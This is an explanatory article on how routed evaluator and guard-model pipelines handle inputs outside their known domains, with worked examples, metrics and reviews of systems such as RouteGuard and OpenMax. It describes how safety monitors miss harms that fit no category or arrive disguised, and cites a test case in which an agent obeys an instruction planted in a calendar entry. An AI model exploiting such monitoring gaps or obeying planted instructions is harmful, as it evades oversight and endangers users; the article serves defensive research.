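# Detecting when an input fits none of an evaluator's known domains

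## Routers, evaluators and inputs from outside their domains

An evaluator is a model or a person that judges an AI system's input or output. Developers use evaluators to train AI models, test them, and monitor them after public release. Some evaluators are reward models, which give a response a numerical score that training is designed to increase. Others are LLM judges, large language models that grade a response against written instructions. Guard models are classifiers that label prompts, responses or whole conversations as safe or unsafe.

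Few evaluators are equally good on all topics. A developer may therefore keep one for each known domain (a category of input for which the developer has both training data and an evaluator) and use a router to select an evaluator for each input. Together, the router and evaluators form a routed evaluation pipeline, which works well as long as every input belongs to a known domain. A novel input, which belongs to none of these domains, can cause misrouting, meaning that the router sends it to an evaluator that wasn't built for it or lets it through unexamined when it needed examining.

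### Why developers build pipelines with specialists

The usual argument for specialists starts from uneven performance. Wu and Lu (2025) point out in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* that the top model overall on RewardBench 2, a test suite for reward models, beats the runner-up on mathematics and safety but loses to it on factuality. LLM judges are uneven too. *JudgePanel* (2026) gives the example of Skywork-Critic-70B, which does well on one benchmark for judges and poorly on another. A developer could run every model on every input and combine the verdicts, but with N models that takes N calls per input, which a router reduces to one.

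Guard models pose a further difficulty because different risks call for different rules. An AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks a rule about agents, but not the rules on hate speech or cyberattacks. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, argue that training a single model on such different criteria blurs the boundaries between them. They built a router with five small specialist models. On its own categories, the agent-safety specialist scored 94 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false detections, compared with 81 for an all-purpose guard model of the same size. The pipeline had almost no advantage in judging whether a conversation was safe overall, since the best all-purpose model matched its accuracy of 89.2%.

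Using a router can also make an evaluator easier to maintain. Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, trained one small reward model per domain and a router to choose among them. To add a domain, a developer trains one more reward model and retrains the router, without changing the other reward models. Average accuracy over five domains was 70.0%, against 69.7% for a single larger model, so accuracy alone would hardly justify the extra work. But one pass of training took 7,355 seconds instead of 17,392.

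Specialist judges do not help everywhere. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) describes a method that uses a small labelled sample to decide which judges to call for which inputs. On LLMBar, a test of preference judgments that includes deliberately misleading answers, the method reached 73% accuracy with about three and a half calls per input, compared with 67% from calling all seven judges. On a large set of chatbot comparisons, it selected a single judge for all inputs. In healthcare, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 43 of 49 studies used judges with no medical specialisation.

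Zhu and colleagues also require that a routing pipeline be able to determine an input's category before it calls the specialist, so it can't rely on a label that only a human auditor could supply afterwards. The pipeline can't meet this condition for a novel input because none of the listed categories is correct, but an ordinary router will assign one anyway.

### How an ordinary classifier forces a choice

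A common kind of router is a classifier fitted to examples from each known domain. It turns an input into one number per domain, called a logit, which is larger the more the input's features favour that domain over the others. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If the logits are z₁ to z_K, the probability of domain k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

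The denominator adds up the terms for every listed domain, so the probabilities always sum to one. The router picks the largest.

Suppose the domains are medicine, law and code. A user asks an AI system how much cargo a ship can carry on deck before it loses stability, and the pipeline has to check the answer. Perhaps because doctors also write about stability, the classifier produces logits of 2.0 for medicine, 0.5 for law and 0.1 for code. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, which add up to about 10.14. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11, so the pipeline routes the question to medicine.

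The 0.73 is medicine's share on the assumption that one of the three domains is correct. It is not a 73% chance that the question is medical, because the formula has no term for the case where none of the domains is correct. The probabilities also can't all be made small to indicate doubt, because with three domains the largest is always at least one third.

Softmax also discards information that might have helped. Subtract 10 from each logit in the example, giving −8.0, −9.5 and −9.9, and the probabilities come out exactly as before, because the common factor cancels. Very low logits across the board might have hinted that the input resembled nothing in the training data, but after softmax no trace of that remains. (Some novelty scores go back to the raw logits for this reason.)

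Geometrically, each input is a point in a space of features. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) explains that an ordinary classifier divides this whole space among its known classes, including regions where it has had no training examples. It therefore assigns a point from an unknown class to one of the known ones, and that point may lie far from any boundary between classes, where the classifier's confidence is high. This design rests on the closed-set assumption, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes as the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as training data.

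Better training on the known classes may not fix this, because a classifier learns whatever tells those classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a model trained only on cats and dogs that is shown a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the model may confidently label it a cat or a dog, although it looks like neither. The model's training did not require it to learn the features that cats and dogs share and airplanes lack.

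The evaluator at the end of the pipeline has the same limitation. The medicine judge will grade the answer about deck cargo, and an 8 out of 10 for that answer looks the same in the records as an 8 for one about dosage. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports how much accuracy can drop for one type of evaluator, the probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from elsewhere, depending on the model and dataset.

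Some routers do not use softmax. Mo and colleagues built one that writes out a set of domains, which may be empty. They call the empty set the null route, meaning that no specialist needs to look at the input. In their system, an empty set therefore means "safe". It would be useful for detecting inputs outside the known domains if it meant "unknown" instead.

### Four inputs that call for different treatment

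Rejecting every input whose top probability falls below a limit can let through inputs that fit no domain and reject inputs that fit two. A limit of 0.6 accepts the ship question, whose top probability is 0.73. Suppose a patient asks whether a surgeon's mistake is grounds for a lawsuit, and the router gives medicine 0.48, law 0.47 and code 0.05. The same limit rejects this question, although the medicine and law evaluators are well equipped to handle it between them.

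The lawsuit question is an ambiguous input between two known domains, so it makes sense to send it to both evaluators and combine their results. Such inputs are common, at least in safety data. In the benchmark of 32,460 conversations that Mo and colleagues assembled, 35% of the unsafe examples violate more than one category. Ambiguous inputs also cause routing errors unrelated to novelty. In *MoDEM*, Simonds, Kurniawan and Lau (2024) route questions to specialist models that answer them. They report that their router sent a question about burial without a casket to "other" when the benchmark had it under health, though a person might have done the same. Li and colleagues separate uncertainty about which known label is right from uncertainty about whether any known label applies, and they argue that many methods meant to detect the second kind measure the first.

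An input from a known domain can also be in an unfamiliar style. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) took safe conversations of a kind their monitors knew and machine-translated them into Swahili. Their guard model alone flagged none of them. When they added a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data, the combination flagged 98.4%. Adding twenty Swahili examples to the detector's reference data cut that to 7.6%. A few examples can therefore be enough to stop most of these flags, but someone should first confirm that the evaluator can handle the unfamiliar style. This test doesn't confirm that for the guard model, because every conversation was safe and a model that understood no Swahili could also have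 flagged none.

The ship question belongs to a new domain. Adjusting the router doesn't help, because the pipeline has no qualified evaluator to route to. The pipeline can abstain, giving no verdict, or escalate, passing the input to a more capable or more expensive evaluator or to a person. If questions about ships keep arriving, the developer may collect examples and build an evaluator for them.

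Some inputs are designed to mislead the router. A user who wants malicious code might disguise the request as a medical case history, so that the router sends it to the evaluator for medicine instead of the one for code. Finding a better-qualified evaluator only partly solves this, because the user can see what gets through and try again. Researchers disagree about how easy such inputs are to detect. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that attacks must depart from the statistical regularities of ordinary language to work, and that a detector can exploit this. The argument is more persuasive for strings of odd symbols than for a well-written case history.

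It is hard to tell these cases apart with a single number. The lawsuit question gets a low top probability and the ship question a high one, so treating low confidence as a sign of novelty would flag the lawsuit question and miss the ship question. Distance from the training data may be large for the ship question, but it was also large for harmless Swahili text.

### Kinds of shift, and degrees of novelty

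Researchers call these gaps between training data and new data distribution shifts, and they distinguish two main kinds. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines both using a joint distribution over inputs X and labels Y. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while the set of labels stays the same. The Swahili conversations are an example, because their form is new but the right label hasn't changed. In semantic shift, new classes appear, so P(Y) changes and P(X) changes with it. The ship question is an example, as is the survey's case of people uploading selfies to a food classifier.

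Adversarial inputs are harder to place in this scheme. Yang and colleagues list them under covariate shift, which fits when the input disguises a familiar kind of harmful request. If the disguised request is of a kind new to the pipeline, the input shows both covariate and semantic shift.

Papers define these shifts differently, which matters when comparing them. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) treat semantic shift and covariate shift as separate axes. They test semantic shift with held-out image categories and covariate shift with altered versions of familiar categories. However, their formal definition of semantic shift holds P(X) fixed and lets only the relation between input and label change. A new subject nearly always brings new inputs, so the definition from Yang and colleagues suits routing better.

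Two fields mainly target semantic shift. Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from classes that were absent in training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Read literally, that definition includes covariate shift, but many papers leave it out. *COOkeD* (2025), for example, counts covariate-shifted inputs as known because the classifier should be able to handle them, an assumption that needs to be tested for an evaluator.

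Novel inputs can also be near, meaning they closely resemble known ones, or far, meaning they plainly do not. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measures this distance by meaning alone. In *COOkeD*, near inputs have only semantic shift, while far inputs have covariate shift as well. Under *COOkeD*'s definition, the ship question is near, however remote its subject, if the user typed it in the same plain English as other users' medical questions.

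Researchers have no clear consensus on which semantic shifts should make an input count as out-of-distribution, according to *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024), so the boundary of a known domain is unsettled. In a pipeline, the boundary depends on which inputs the evaluator judges correctly. For example, a question about the right dose of a horse medicine falls within the medicine evaluator's domain if that evaluator judges veterinary answers correctly, which the developer can test with a batch of labelled examples.

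### How researchers measure detection

Most detectors give each input a novelty score, which is meant to be higher when the input is less like the known domains. The pipeline flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more novel inputs but also raises more false alarms, each of which takes time or money to handle.

The most common summary of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

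Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate comes closer to what an operator needs to know. Feng and colleagues choose a threshold t for the monitor's score S(x) so that P(S(x) > t) = 0.01 when x is a safe conversation of a familiar kind. They then report P(S(x) > t) for unsafe conversations, which is the share that the monitor catches. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which concerns attacks on models that take images as well as text, found that most existing detectors caught very few attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and often almost none.

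FPR@95, the false-positive rate at 95% recall, has two meanings. Image papers usually treat known inputs as the positive class, as do Yang and colleagues. FPR@95 is then the share of novel inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. Ganguly and colleagues, writing about safety, treat harmful prompts as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of safe prompts that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. Lower is better under both conventions, but values from one can't be compared with values from the other.

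Two hypothetical detectors show how much the readings can differ. Each scores 100 known inputs and 100 novel ones. Detector A ranks 90 of the novel inputs above every known input and the other 10 below every known input, which could happen if those 10 looked exactly like routine medical questions. Detector B ranks 90 of the known inputs below every novel input and the other 10 above every novel input, which could happen if those 10 were in Swahili.

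| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Novel inputs caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | 90% | 0% |
| FPR@95, image papers: novel inputs accepted when 95% of known ones are accepted | 10% | 100% |
| FPR@95, safety reading: known inputs flagged when 95% of novel ones are caught | 100% | 10% |

AUROC does not distinguish detector A from detector B, and the two versions of FPR@95 rank them in opposite orders. Detector A is useful to an operator who can tolerate some misses, but detector B is better for one who must catch nearly everything and has the capacity to review a tenth of ordinary traffic.

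A false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless inputs the tester counts. The monitor that flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations had a 1% false-alarm rate on the familiar English conversations that Feng and colleagues used to set its threshold.

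## What routed evaluators do with an input that fits no category

A router can handle a novel input in one of three ways. It may send the input to the wrong specialist, as in the example of the ship question and the medicine evaluator. It may choose the null route, so that no specialist evaluates the input. Or it may pass the input to a default generalist, an evaluator intended for any topic. The outcome depends largely on which outputs the designers gave the router.

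### RouteGuard's routing rule

RouteGuard, a pipeline by Mo and colleagues, groups 15 categories of harm into five domains and has one specialist for each domain. The agent-safety specialist handles a single category. The cybersecurity specialist also covers copyright violations and leaks of sensitive information, and the physical-harm specialist covers categories including weapons, self-harm and animal abuse. Of the other two specialists, one handles social risks such as hate speech and the other handles non-violent misconduct.

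Let D_i be the set of categories that belong to specialist i, and let V* be the set of categories that a conversation x really violates. The router learns to output

R*(x) = {i : V* ∩ D_i ≠ ∅},

which means every specialist with at least one violated category in its domain. If the conversation violates nothing, this set is empty and the router takes the null route. Otherwise each selected specialist returns E_i(x), the violated categories in its own domain, or "none". The pipeline's verdict is the union of these answers:

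V(x) = ⋃ E_i(x), taken over all i in R(x).

If V(x) is empty, RouteGuard outputs "safe".

Because of the union, a flag from one specialist is enough for the pipeline to label a conversation unsafe. This works well for harms that fall under several categories. In one test conversation, a user asks an AI agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent obeys. The correct labels are agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent misconduct, so if the router calls all three specialists, all three have to miss the harm before the pipeline outputs "safe".

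Mo and colleagues trained each specialist to return "none" both when the conversation is safe and when every violation in it belongs to another specialist. This discourages specialists from flagging things outside their domains. So a "none" from the social-risk specialist doesn't rule out a cyberattack, for example. Treating a conversation as safe because every specialist returned "none" is justified only if the five domains together cover every kind of harm.

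### A harm that no specialist covers

Suppose RouteGuard had no physical-harm domain and a user asked how to poison a neighbour's dog. The only violated category would be outside every D_i, so V* ∩ D_i would be empty for each specialist. Under the routing rule, the router should then output the empty set, and RouteGuard would label the request safe. If the router instead sent the request to the social-risk specialist, that specialist should return "none", and the verdict would still be "safe". RouteGuard would flag the request only if a specialist mislabelled it, for example as harassment.

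A router and specialists that followed their training perfectly would let through every harm outside their categories, so this failure doesn't come from poor training. A system that followed its training less closely might catch a few of these harms by accident.

RouteGuard itself may lack a specialist for one of its categories. The paper's list of specialists covers only 14 of the 15 categories, omitting terrorism and organised crime, which is the sole label on 154 unsafe conversations. The omission is probably an error in the write-up. But if the system really had no specialist for that category, the null route would count as the correct output for all 154 conversations, even though they are unsafe.

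Harms that fit no category are rarer when the categories are broad. "Non-violent unethical behavior", for example, could cover many kinds of misconduct that its creators never thought of. The specialist may not flag them, though, because it learned the category from particular examples.

### RouteGuard on unfamiliar sources

To test RouteGuard, Mo and colleagues assembled GuardZoo from nine existing safety datasets. Three language models from different companies judged whether each conversation was safe and, if not, which of the 15 categories it violated. The models agreed completely on 20,133 conversations, and human annotators settled the other 12,327. Mo and colleagues then held out two of the nine datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation (6,663 conversations in total). They trained on 80% of the remaining conversations and kept 20% for testing on familiar sources.

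The table compares RouteGuard with three all-purpose guard models trained on the same data. It also includes a simpler router that uses RouteGuard's five specialists but picks among them by copying the labels of the most similar training conversations. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy and F1, as explained below.

| System | Unsafe F1, familiar sources | Unsafe F1, held-out sources | Accuracy, held-out sources | Unsafe held-out conversations caught (approx.) |
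|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.48 | 66.33 | 87.09% | 850 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.26 | 36.94 | 81.45% | 360 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 90.46 | 66.11 | 84.77% | 990 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.88 | 65.64 | 83.88% | 1,030 |
| Nearest-neighbour router, same specialists | 71.45 | 29.47 | 79.53% | 280 |

Mo and colleagues conclude that separating routing from specialist judgment can make a pipeline more robust to new sources. The comparison with Qwen3Guard-8B supports this, and is fair because they built RouteGuard's router and specialists from models in the same family. But LlamaGuard3-8B, which has no router, comes within a quarter of a point of RouteGuard on held-out F1. The choice of base model seems to matter about as much as routing.

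The fall in F1 is also hard to interpret, because F1 depends on how common unsafe conversations are. A system that catches 98% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 24% of safe ones would have an F1 of about 92 on a test set where 60% of conversations are unsafe. If only 20% were unsafe, the same system would wrongly flag many more safe conversations, and its F1 would drop to about 67. Judging by the reported scores, GuardZoo's two test sets differ by roughly this much, with about 60% of conversations unsafe in the set from familiar sources and between 15% and 24% in the held-out set.

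The number of unsafe conversations that each system caught gives a clearer picture. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts unsafe conversations caught, FP counts false alarms and FN counts misses. The total number of errors, FP + FN, follows from the accuracy. Rearranging gives

TP = F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1)).

RouteGuard-8B is more accurate than LlamaGuard3-8B on unfamiliar sources because it flags less. LlamaGuard3-8B caught about 140 more unsafe conversations but raised about 300 more false alarms. RouteGuard's accuracy of 87.09% on 6,663 conversations means about 860 errors, so its number of true positives is 0.6633 × 860 / 0.6734, or about 850. Flagging less may suit a chatbot with mostly harmless traffic, but it is a poor choice for an operator mainly worried about missing unsafe conversations.

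The last row of the table shows how much the results depend on the router. With the same five specialists, the nearest-neighbour router caught about 280 unsafe conversations, compared with 850 for RouteGuard. The specialists could have flagged at least 570 more, but the nearest-neighbour router sent them to the wrong specialist or to none.

None of this tests a new kind of harm. The held-out conversations come from new sources, but the annotators labelled them with the same 15 categories. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover rapidly emerging threat types. The dog-poisoning case above follows from the routing rule, and the held-out results neither confirm nor contradict it. (Some developers add a separate novelty detector to a guard model to catch such cases.)

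### Reward models and judges outside their training data

A router over reward models usually has no option to choose none of them. RODOS, a system by Namgoong and colleagues, always picks one of its five reward models. An input that fits none of their domains therefore always goes to a reward model specialized in a different domain, which still returns a score because it cannot abstain. If a developer uses these scores to train a model, that model will learn to produce whatever the wrong reward model scores highly.

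Namgoong and colleagues tested RODOS only on its five domains, each a single dataset, so it's unknown how badly the system would judge an input that fits none of them. They don't report how often the router chose the right domain. They also treat accuracy differences below two percentage points as statistically similar, so RODOS's narrow lead over a single model doesn't show that routing helped. On HellaSwag, a dataset of sentence completions, RODOS was right 49.75% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. It had a reward model trained on that dataset, so even a correctly routed input can reach an evaluator that can't judge it.

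Wu and Lu tested their newer system, BayesianRouter, on a source absent from its training data. The router chooses among four general-purpose reward models and was trained on 50,402 pairs of responses in which human annotators had marked the better one. On new pairs from one of the training sources, the reward model it chose identified the better response 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single reward model. On RewardBench 2, the unfamiliar source, the figures were 87.9% and 87.7%, so the router lost nearly all of its overall advantage. It beat the best single model by 5.7 points in mathematics but trailed it by 2.8 points on following precise instructions.

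BayesianRouter's remedy is to keep learning while the reward models are in use. Nobody supplies correct labels at that stage, so the router is rewarded when the model being trained has a low loss on the chosen reward model's verdicts. Wu and Lu recognise that this might favour reward models that merely agree with the model being trained. They argue that the loss can't stay low for long in such cases, because training on other reward models' verdicts soon changes what the model produces. In a simulation with known labels, the updates raised accuracy from 87.9% to 88.2%, so they seem to do little harm but help only slightly.

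LLM judges fine-tuned for a particular kind of question also lose accuracy on questions they haven't seen. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to choose the correct one of two answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. They trained 18 judges, one for each combination of three base models, three training methods and two sets of training answers. They then tested each judge on new answers to its training questions and to other questions from the same collection. Seventeen of the 18 judges were between 2.1 and 10.2 percentage points less accurate on the unseen questions. Judges built on the largest base model tended to lose the most accuracy.

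The judges may have memorised solutions to the seen questions, which could explain part of this gap. But all the questions came from one subject and shared one style, so a mathematics judge would probably do no better on a question about ships.

### Routers that choose among general models

Routers that choose which model answers a question have been tested more strictly than routers that choose an evaluator, using whole domains left out of the training data. The answering models are generalists, so each will attempt any question.

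*SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) presents a router that describes each query with 16 judgments, such as whether it needs mathematical reasoning and how exact the answer must be, and uses them to predict how well each of 20 small models would do. With all domains represented in training, the router's choices were right 72.6% of the time, averaged over 15 datasets. Holding out one domain at a time (mathematics, code, logic, knowledge or emotional understanding) lowered this to 65.7%, below the 69.2% that always using Qwen3-8B, the best single model, would have given.

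Perifanis and colleagues' explanation also applies to evaluators. The router can still describe a question from the missing domain correctly. With mathematics held out, for example, it can identify that a question needs long, exact mathematical reasoning, but it has no evidence about which of the 20 models is good at that.

The drop in accuracy varies widely with the kind of novelty. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) tested six routers on a pool of nine models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They first trained the routers on science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and tested them on the humanities and social sciences. Accuracy was 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points lower than when the same routers were trained on the full mix of data. They then removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard research-level questions, from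 the training data and tested the routers on it. This lowered accuracy by 6.4 to 26.2 points. The worst-hit router got 12.8% right, compared with 39.0% when its training had included such questions.

Routing thus suffered little when the subject was new but the exam format was familiar, and suffered more when the questions were much harder. A router trained on easier questions may have learned to choose small models, which usually suffice for those questions but are a poor choice for research-level ones.

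### What a safety router learns to do under shift

The result of each of these comparisons depends on the baseline for the router. A common baseline is the best fixed model, the single model that would have done best if it had answered everything. But researchers often identify that model from the test results, which a developer choosing a model in advance doesn't have.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured how much this matters for routers that try to choose the model least likely to give a harmful answer. Their main dataset has 44 models' responses to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They held out whole categories and compared the router with two fixed models: one chosen on the training categories, and one chosen with the test labels. In pools of five models, the average rates of harmful answers were:

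| Choice of model | Harmful answers on held-out categories |
|---|---|
| Fixed model, chosen with test labels | 6.5% |
| Router | 13.9% |
| Fixed model, chosen without test labels | 16.2% |

The router fell short of the fixed model chosen in hindsight, but on average it did slightly better than the fixed model a developer could actually have chosen. Almost none of that small gain came from matching requests with models. In 82% to 91% of the combinations of model pool and held-out categories, the router sent every request to the same model, which was the one the developer would have chosen without a router.

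The reason lies in how Bhatti and Vaddina let the router hedge. For each model i, it computes the score

s_i(x) = λ p_i(x) + (1 − λ) p̄_i,

where p_i(x) is the predicted probability that model i gives a harmful answer to request x, and p̄_i is the average of those predictions over all requests. The router picks the model with the lowest score. With λ = 1 it relies entirely on its prediction for the request at hand. With λ = 0 the request drops out of the formula and the router always picks the same model. Bhatti and Vaddina tuned λ on training categories, holding some of them out in turn, and the best value was nearly always zero. Predictions about individual requests weren't reliable enough on unfamiliar categories to be worth using.

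When they instead split the requests at random, so that every category appeared in training, the router did use different models for different requests, and it beat even the fixed model chosen in hindsight. Its predictions of which requests would produce harmful answers had an AUROC of 0.86 on the random split and 0.65 with categories held out. A developer who tests a router only on a random split will therefore see a benefit that may not exist for new kinds of request.

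The advantage of hindsight varies across datasets. Three of the seven safety datasets that Bhatti and Vaddina examined met their preregistered test. On the benchmark that Perifanis and colleagues used, hindsight gave no advantage with the full pool of 20 models, even with whole datasets held out. The 69.2% for Qwen3-8B is therefore probably close to what a developer could have achieved without a router, and SeLMRoute's 65.7% on missing domains is a real loss.

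### When a wrong choice is expensive

The harm from misrouting an input depends on how much worse the chosen evaluator judges it than the right one would have. General models overlap in what they can do, so there is often no difference. In the pool of nine models that Varshney and colleagues assembled, all nine answered the same 52.5% of the questions correctly and failed on the same 12.8%, so the router's choice could affect the result on only the remaining 34.7%. Reward models overlap too. When Wu and Lu picked one of their four at random for each pair, accuracy on the unfamiliar source was 84.5%, only about three points below the best single model.

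RouteGuard's specialists have almost no overlap because Mo and colleagues trained each of them to ignore the others' categories. If the router sends a cyberattack only to the hate-speech specialist, the expected output is "none" and the attack goes undetected.

In one experiment, Mo and colleagues compared the two designs by replacing the five specialists with five models that had each learned all 15 categories. They tested both sets with a small and a larger router. With the small router, the all-category models were slightly better at naming the violated categories. With the larger router, they improved little, while the specialists improved enough to overtake them. This fits the idea that specialists depend more on good routing. However, the experiment used familiar sources, and nobody appears to have repeated it with inputs from outside every category.

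General models aren't necessarily interchangeable, either. Varshney and colleagues also studied a pool of 20 small models that disagreed on 86% of questions, so the choice of model usually mattered there. The 26-point loss on Humanity's Last Exam also came from a pool of general models. A wrong choice does little harm when the alternatives are about equally good at the task, which isn't the case in pools that mix strong and weak models.

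This suggests using a default generalist, preferably a strong one, for inputs that fit no specialist, but it is hard to know when to call it. Perifanis and colleagues tried to measure their router's uncertainty about each query by the spread of its 16 judgments. They set a threshold using familiar domains, then applied it to queries from domains the router had never seen. About 97% of those queries passed as familiar enough, and rejecting the rest raised accuracy only from 65.32% to 65.38%. The spread measured uncertainty about how to describe a query, and the router could identify a mathematics question as mathematics with little uncertainty.

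A developer who runs the generalist on every input doesn't have to decide when to call it, but this adds one call per input. A guard pipeline could then flag any input that either the generalist or a specialist flags. On GuardZoo's held-out sources, combining RouteGuard with LlamaGuard3-8B in this way would catch at least the 990 unsafe conversations that LlamaGuard3-8B catches alone, with at least as many false alarms. But that version of LlamaGuard3-8B learned the same 15 categories as the specialists, so it may well miss the same kinds of unsafe input.

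## Open-set recognition: limiting the region each class can claim

Open-set recognition limits the region of feature space assigned to each known class, rather than letting the classifier divide the whole space among them. It rejects inputs that fall outside all of these regions. Researchers developed most of its methods on images, but a router that sorts questions by topic has the same problem.

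### Open space risk

*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) sorts classes by what a developer has at training time. A known class has labelled examples. A "known unknown" class has examples of things to reject, such as miscellaneous background images. An "unknown unknown" class has neither examples nor a description, and open-set recognition is mainly about these classes. For a router trained on medicine, law and code, a file of old off-topic questions would contain known unknowns. A question about deck cargo would be an unknown unknown if the file had nothing like it.

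Scheirer and colleagues formalised the problem in 2013. They call the part of feature space far from the training data open space, O. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier assigns x to any known class and 0 where it rejects x. The open space risk is then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where S is the whole space under consideration. The denominator measures the region that the classifier labels as known, and the numerator measures how much of that region is open space.

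Suppose the feature space has an area of 100 and the training data for the three domains occupy patches with a total area of 12. An ordinary classifier assigns the whole space to the three domains, so its open space risk is 88/100, or 0.88. A classifier that assigns them only the patches and a surrounding margin of area 8 has a risk of 8/20, or 0.40.

A classifier could lower this risk by rejecting nearly everything, including ordinary medical questions. The objective therefore adds the usual training error, R_ε, with a constant λ that sets how much it counts:

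minimise R_O(f) + λ R_ε(f).

This definition is more of a guiding principle than something a developer can calculate. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, point out that it doesn't specify how to measure "far", or in which space. The definition also weights every part of open space equally, although real novel inputs probably cluster in some parts and never appear in others.

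Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-Set machine starts from a classifier that uses a single flat boundary to separate a class from everything else. It adds a second, parallel boundary and assigns an input to the class only if it falls in the slab between the two. This excludes a lot of open space, but the slab still extends without limit in every direction parallel to its sides.

### Openness

Openness describes how many unknown classes a test contains relative to the known ones. It is 0 when there are none. The 2013 formula is

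O = 1 − √(2|C_TR| / (|C_TA| + |C_TE|)),

where |C_TR| is the number of classes in training, |C_TA| the number the system has to recognise and |C_TE| the number in the test. Geng and colleagues noticed that it can go wrong. With 10 training classes, 3 to recognise and 15 in the test, openness comes out at −0.05. Their corrected version replaces |C_TA| with |C_TR|:

O* = 1 − √(2|C_TR| / (|C_TR| + |C_TE|)).

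If developers train a router on medicine, law and code, then test it on those three plus shipping and cooking, the corrected openness is 1 − √(6/8), or about 0.13. With nine extra domains instead of two, it is about 0.37.

A higher openness value doesn't necessarily mean a harder test. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photo collection, with categories from outside that set. Going from 1,000 random unknown categories to 10,000 raised the corrected openness from 0.18 to 0.59, but AUROC fell by only about 0.006. When they kept the number at 1,000 but chose categories closer in meaning to the known ones, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.06 lower than with distant categories. For a router, which domains are missing probably matters more than how many.

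### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax was the first open-set method for deep networks. It replaces softmax with a version that has an extra "unknown" class, and it doesn't require retraining the network.

1. For each training image, record the activation vector, which is the list of its scores (logits) for all classes. For each class j, average the vectors of the correctly classified images to get a mean vector μ_j.
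2. Measure how far each of those images lies from μ_j. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the main tests). The fitted curve F_j(d) estimates the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for class j.
3. For a new input, rank the classes by score and take the top α (10 in the tests). Give the class at rank i the weight ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) × F_i(d_i), where d_i is the input's distance from that class's mean. All other classes keep a weight of 1.
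4. Multiply each score v_i by its weight, and add up the amounts removed to get a score for "unknown": v_0 = Σ v_i (1 − ω_i).
5. Apply softmax to all the scores, including v_0. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

(The algorithm as printed has 1 − F_i in step 3 where this version has F_i. That would penalise an input for being close to a class, so the version here follows the paper's verbal description.)

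The ship question from earlier had scores of 2.0 for medicine, 0.5 for law and 0.1 for code, and softmax gave medicine a probability of 0.73. If α is 3, and F is 0.9 for both medicine and law because the question is far from their means, the weights are 0.4 for medicine, 0.7 for law and 1 for code. The weighted scores are 0.8, 0.35 and 0.1, and "unknown" receives 1.2 + 0.15 = 1.35. After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 0.45 and medicine has 0.26, so the router rejects the question. If the question had been close to the medicine mean, with F at 0.05, medicine would have had a probability of 0.65.

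The method uses the whole pattern of scores. A real photo of a hammerhead shark also gets fairly high scores for other sharks and large fish. A "fooling" image, optimised to score highly as a hammerhead but unrecognisable to a person, usually lacks that pattern and so lies far from the class mean.

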